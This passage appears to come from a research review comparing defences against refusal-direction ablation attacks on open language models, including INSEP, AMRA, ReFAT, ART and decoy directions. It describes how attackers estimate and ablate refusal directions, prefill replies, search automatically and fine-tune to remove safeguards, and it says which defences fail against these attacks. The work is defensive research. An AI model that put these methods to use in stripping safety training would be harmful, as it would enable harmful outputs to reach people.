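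Model size had no consistent effect. Scores did not rise steadily from 1 to 14 billion parameters, either without a defence or with INSEP. The two OLMo 2 models are the closest to a controlled comparison, and their average composite scores without a defence were almost equal (0.512 and 0.527). The larger one did better against the strongest attack, with a harm score of 0.563 compared with 0.806. But the undefended Qwen3 14B, which is slightly larger, had a harm score of 0.928 under the same attack.

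### Low harm from broken models

LAT on Llama 3.2 1B had an average harm score of 0.003, the lowest of any defence on any model. It also refused almost 87% of harmless requests, and its MMLU score fell from 46.7% to 30.9%. Its composite is

0.997 × 0.132 × 0.662 = 0.087

which is the lowest on that model. LAT did not do this everywhere. On Qwen2.5 it refused only about 8% of harmless requests, and the team found that the outcome often depended on the random seed.

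Other defences failed by making models incoherent or evasive. After circuit-breaker training, Mistral had a harm score of 0.011, but only 62% of its replies were coherent. Booster reduced the same model to 10% coherent replies and an MMLU score close to guessing. AMRA produced the evasive Gemma 2 2B described in the first section. ART also made Llama 3.2 1B evasive, with only 67% of its replies direct. On six of the eight models, another defence had a lower harm score than INSEP, but each time that defence had degraded the model.

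The composite doesn't remove this problem entirely. With harm taken from the worst attack, circuit breakers beat INSEP on Mistral by 0.581 to 0.559, even though more than a third of the replies from the circuit-breaker model were incoherent. Because the composite multiplies its factors, very low harm can offset a good deal of incoherent text. INSEP also did worse on Mistral than on any other model, with harm scores from 0.231 to 0.373 across the five attacks.

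ReFAT, by contrast, scored poorly because the attacks worked. Its lowest behavioural measure on any model was 0.928, higher than the 0.897 for the undefended models, so it never broke a model or made one badly overcautious. INSEP's worst behaviour was on Phi-4, where over-refusal rose from 10% to 22%.

### How INSEP makes activations overlap

INSEP trains the model so that comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts reveals little. With p = r·x for the part of an activation along the refusal direction, the separability of the two groups is

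d = (mean p on harmful − mean p on harmless)² / (variance of p on harmful + variance of p on harmless)

In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the harmful mean lies 5 units along r and the harmless mean lies at 0. If p has a variance of 1 in each group, d = 25/2 = 12.5. If the means were only half a unit apart, d would be 0.125. The model can't lower d just by shrinking its activations, because halving them all, for example, would divide both the numerator and the denominator by four.

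A model could also lower d by losing its ability to recognise harm, and it would then stop refusing. INSEP therefore adds three terms that train the model to reproduce the original model's refusals of harmful prompts, reproduce its answers to harmless ones, and refuse even after an agreeing opening. At each step, the method draws 128 prompts of each kind and trains on the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart. It also recomputes the direction at each step, as an attacker would on the finished model.

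The team checked the effect on Llama 3.2 1B. Before training, a random harmful prompt extended further along the refusal direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time. After training, this fell to 48.8%, about chance. Ablating the newly estimated direction produced a harm score of 0.032, compared with 0.540 in the undefended model.

A different direction still separated the two groups with 99.9% accuracy. Ablating the equivalent direction in the undefended model raised harm to 0.395, but in the INSEP model the ablation had almost no effect (0.036). The same direction already separated the prompts at the first layer, so it probably reflects what the prompts are about. These results suggest that the INSEP model's refusals depend on neither direction. Nobody has yet found what they do depend on. Overcaution is an unlikely explanation, since the model's over-refusal rate rose only from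 6.0% to 8.7%.

### How much the overlap contributes

INSEP includes a good deal of ordinary safety training, and the team measured its share by retraining the Qwen2.5 model with parts of the method missing:

| Version | Composite | Harm, plain ablation | Harm, automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full INSEP | 0.878 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| No refusal term | 0.798 | 0.263 | 0.156 |
| No prefilling term | 0.774 | 0.270 | 0.181 |
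| No separability term, prompts chosen at random | 0.692 | 0.430 | 0.381 |
| No term for harmless answers | 0.486 | 0.030 | 0.063 |
| Undefended | 0.470 | 0.801 | 0.847 |

(The full version differs slightly from the one in the main test because the team trained it again.)

Without separability, INSEP loses its only distinctive part and becomes fine-tuning on the model's own refusals and answers, including some refusals that follow an agreeing opening. This fine-tuning alone closed a little over half of the gap between the undefended model and full INSEP. It also scored higher than every rival at default settings, the best of which was ART at 0.607. Overlapping activations therefore can't account for all of INSEP's lead in the main test, and any method that added the same behavioural terms could gain some of that lead.

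Without the overlap, harm under plain ablation was eight times as high. The version with no term for harmless answers had lower harm under plain ablation than full INSEP, but only 59% of its replies were coherent.

### Disguising the refusal direction

AMRA and a newer method, decoy directions, leave the difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the model and try to make the attacker measure it wrongly. In *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, Truong (2026) does this by editing the weights directly, without training. If a component would add a vector u to the residual stream, the edited component adds

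u' = u − r(r·u) + a(r·u)

where a, the alias, is a small random vector. Take u = (7, 1) and r = (0.6, 0.8), so that r·u = 5, and let a = (0.1, −0.05). The component then adds (4, −3) + (0.5, −0.25) = (4.5, −3.25). A harmless output of (4, −3) has no part along r and stays the same, so the two outputs are now only 0.56 units apart instead of 5. A second set of edits adjusts the later matrices so that they respond to the alias as they used to respond to the refusal signal.

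An attacker who managed to isolate the alias could ablate that instead. The alias must be too small and irregular to find, yet the later layers must still read it accurately, and it was hard to meet both requirements. Truong tested the method on two models, using a score that is higher when a model keeps more of its refusal. On Llama 3 8B, the method raised the score after ablation from 5.7 to 7.8, with hardly any loss of knowledge. On Gemma 2 9B, it raised the score from −16.0 to −1.3, still far below the unattacked model's 7.1, and accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 56.2% to 33.6%.

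In the common test, the damage to Gemma recurred on a smaller model, where MMLU accuracy fell from 58.2% to 28.5%. On Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral, AMRA left the model's behaviour nearly intact but allowed average harm of 0.385 and 0.541 respectively. AMRA's results also varied widely between runs. Over three runs on Qwen2.5, the standard error of its composite score was 0.197, compared with 0.016 for INSEP.

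Muhamed and colleagues introduced decoy directions in September 2026. The method converts a few MLP neurons so that they respond to the refusal signal, which lies along a direction r, by writing a larger shift along a perpendicular direction u. Suppose harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by 5 units along r, and the decoy adds 20 units along u. The attacker then finds the difference 5r + 20u, which points mostly along u and has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with r. If a later layer writes a refusal signal along r alone, ablating the attacker's direction removes only 0.24², or 6%, of that signal.

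If the decoy is still present beside the refusal signal, however, the same ablation removes both completely. This may be why, in Qwen3 8B, ablation succeeded on 35% of requests when decoys were placed before the layers that produce refusal, but on 80% when they were placed among those layers.

In its developers' tests on six model families, the method kept the success rate of attacks that ablate the estimated direction between 0% and 8%. Each optimisation run took about two minutes on one processor. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate rose to 18% under an automated search and to 65% when the attacker repeatedly estimated new directions. The method came out too late for the common test, so there is no direct comparison with INSEP.

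### How fair the comparison was

INSEP's inventors also designed the test, and several of their choices favoured it. The attacks estimated their directions from prompts in the same public collections that INSEP trained on. This overlap may not matter much, because when the team tried an attacker with unrelated prompts on Llama 3.2 1B, harm stayed at 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model. The team also chose INSEP's training data by testing different versions against the attacks on that same small model. Prefilling was the only attack with a dedicated term in INSEP's training, but INSEP's lead barely changes when prefilling is left out of the average (0.789, with ART next at 0.540).

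The treatment of ART is a bigger problem. Its published learning rate is meant for training all of a model's weights, and Brugere and colleagues say that it is too low for the small add-on matrices they trained instead. They found a better rate for two models and used the published one for the other six. Under plain ablation, the average harm scores were:

| Models | Undefended | ART |
|---|---|---|
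| Learning rate adjusted (Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen2.5 7B) | 0.627 | 0.094 |
| Published learning rate (the other six) | 0.398 | 0.460 |

ART worked very well against this attack on the two models where the team had adjusted the rate, although one of them was the evasive Llama. It made the other six slightly more vulnerable. The models differ in other ways too, but ART's low average may reflect its settings more than its design. In Kuo and colleagues' experiment, ART roughly halved the success of ablation on Gemma 3 1B. They also proposed combining it with other defences, whereas the common test used it alone.

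The other competing defences used their published settings on every model. To see how much this mattered, the team trained 100 versions of each of five defences on Qwen2.5 7B and fully tested the three most promising versions of each. The team left out LAT and Booster because of training problems.

| Defence | Default composite | Best tuned composite | Tuned version's harm, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
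| INSEP | 0.865 | 0.949 | 0.055 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.459 | 0.763 | 0.824 |
| AMRA | 0.419 | 0.743 | 0.025 |
| ART | 0.607 | 0.730 | 0.446 |
| ReFAT | 0.292 | 0.398 | 0.713 |

Tuning raised AMRA's score by 0.32 and that of circuit breakers by 0.30, far more than the gaps between most rivals in the main ranking. INSEP at its default settings still beat the best tuned rival. The circuit-breaker gain is partly misleading because the search selected for low harm only under affine ablation and prefilling, and the winning version still had a harm score of 0.824 under plain ablation.

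AMRA's gain holds up better. If harm is taken from its worst attack, the tuned version's composite would be 0.975 × 0.834 × 0.90, or about 0.73. That is close to default INSEP's 0.776 on this model, though tuned INSEP would reach about 0.93. All of these figures come from single training runs, and two of the three INSEP versions the search picked did worse than the default, so differences of about 0.05 mean little.

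Muhamed and colleagues gave their own method, decoy directions, a similar advantage. They tried 30 settings of it on each model, but only three to five of each rival method. In both studies the researchers' own method performed best, which is a good reason to wait for a test by people who invented none of the methods.

No attacker in the common test used gradient search to optimise a new direction against the finished INSEP model, which the team names as a limitation. Such searches have weakened other defences, including the one Coalson and Hong trained. A milder test on Llama 3.2 1B let the attacker look for directions at any of the last five token positions, whereas the main test used only the last. INSEP's worst-case harm was 0.328 in this test, compared with 0.146 in the main one. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered the worst case to 0.133 but took more than three times as many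 training steps.

None of the seven defences withstood harmful fine-tuning. After 100 steps on Llama 3.2 1B, their harm scores ranged from 0.705 to 0.790, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. INSEP scored 0.717, and even Booster, which researchers designed to resist this kind of attack, scored 0.759.

### Why ReFAT did well in one test and badly in another

ReFAT came out of its original study as the best defence against ablation and out of the common test as worse than nothing. Mistral 7B is the only model of the same size and family in both studies, and Muhamed and colleagues tested one too:

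| Study | Measure | Undefended | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Attack success, affine ablation | 85.6% | 21.1% |
| Muhamed and colleagues | Attack success, plain ablation | 86.3% | 57.6% |
| Brugere and colleagues | Harm score, affine ablation | 0.628 | 0.533 |
| Brugere and colleagues | Harm score, plain ablation | 0.720 | 0.588 |

One possible explanation for ReFAT's better results in the original study is that the study used only one attack on the activations, which closely resembled the disturbance in ReFAT's training. That could explain why ReFAT fails against stronger edits, such as the automated search that defeated a released ReFAT model on Llama 3 8B. But it can't explain the common test, where ReFAT also did badly against ablation similar to the disturbance in its training.

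The training data probably explain more. Yu and colleagues used 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless requests from the circuit-breaker dataset, plus the XSTest prompts. Brugere and colleagues had no original code, so they rebuilt the method from the paper and used BeaverTails and Alpaca as training data instead.

The prefilling results suggest that the rebuilt ReFAT training weakened the models' refusals even before their weights were edited, because prefilling leaves the weights unchanged. On Qwen2.5, the training raised harm under prefilling from 0.101 to 0.528, and the average across the eight models rose from 0.339 to 0.503. In the original study, ReFAT had reduced harmful answers to plain requests on all three models, for instance from 41.1% to 5.8% on Mistral. The rebuilt training seems to have made the models more compliant in general, leaving less refusal behaviour for ablation to remove.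 Adding INSEP's prefilling term to ReFAT on Qwen2.5 cut harm under prefilling to 0.199, still about twice the undefended level.

Poor settings are a less convincing explanation, because the search over 100 versions of ReFAT raised its composite score on Qwen2.5 only to 0.398, still below the undefended model's score. The search varied how ReFAT ablates and how much of the model it trains, but used the same data throughout.

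How well ReFAT works also depends on the model. When Muhamed and colleagues trained their own ReFAT versions of models from five families, ablation succeeded on 0.0% of requests to Yi, 7.4% to Gemma 2 and 8.4% to Qwen3, but on 52.9% to GLM-4 and 57.6% to Mistral. A study limited to GLM-4 and Mistral would therefore have cast doubt on the original result, which the other three models confirm.

Some of the good results may also come from incoherent text rather than refusals. The released ReFAT model for Llama 3 8B scored 7.4 out of 10 for conversation before ablation and 2.5 after it, while attack success was only 3%. In the sample replies that Yu and colleagues published, however, the ablated model opened cheerfully, as ablated models often do, and then declined in clear English. Their judges measured only harm, so we can't tell from the scores how typical those replies were. Testing the original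 model against the five attacks, and measuring coherence and directness after ablation, would show whether ReFAT itself fails or only its reconstruction.
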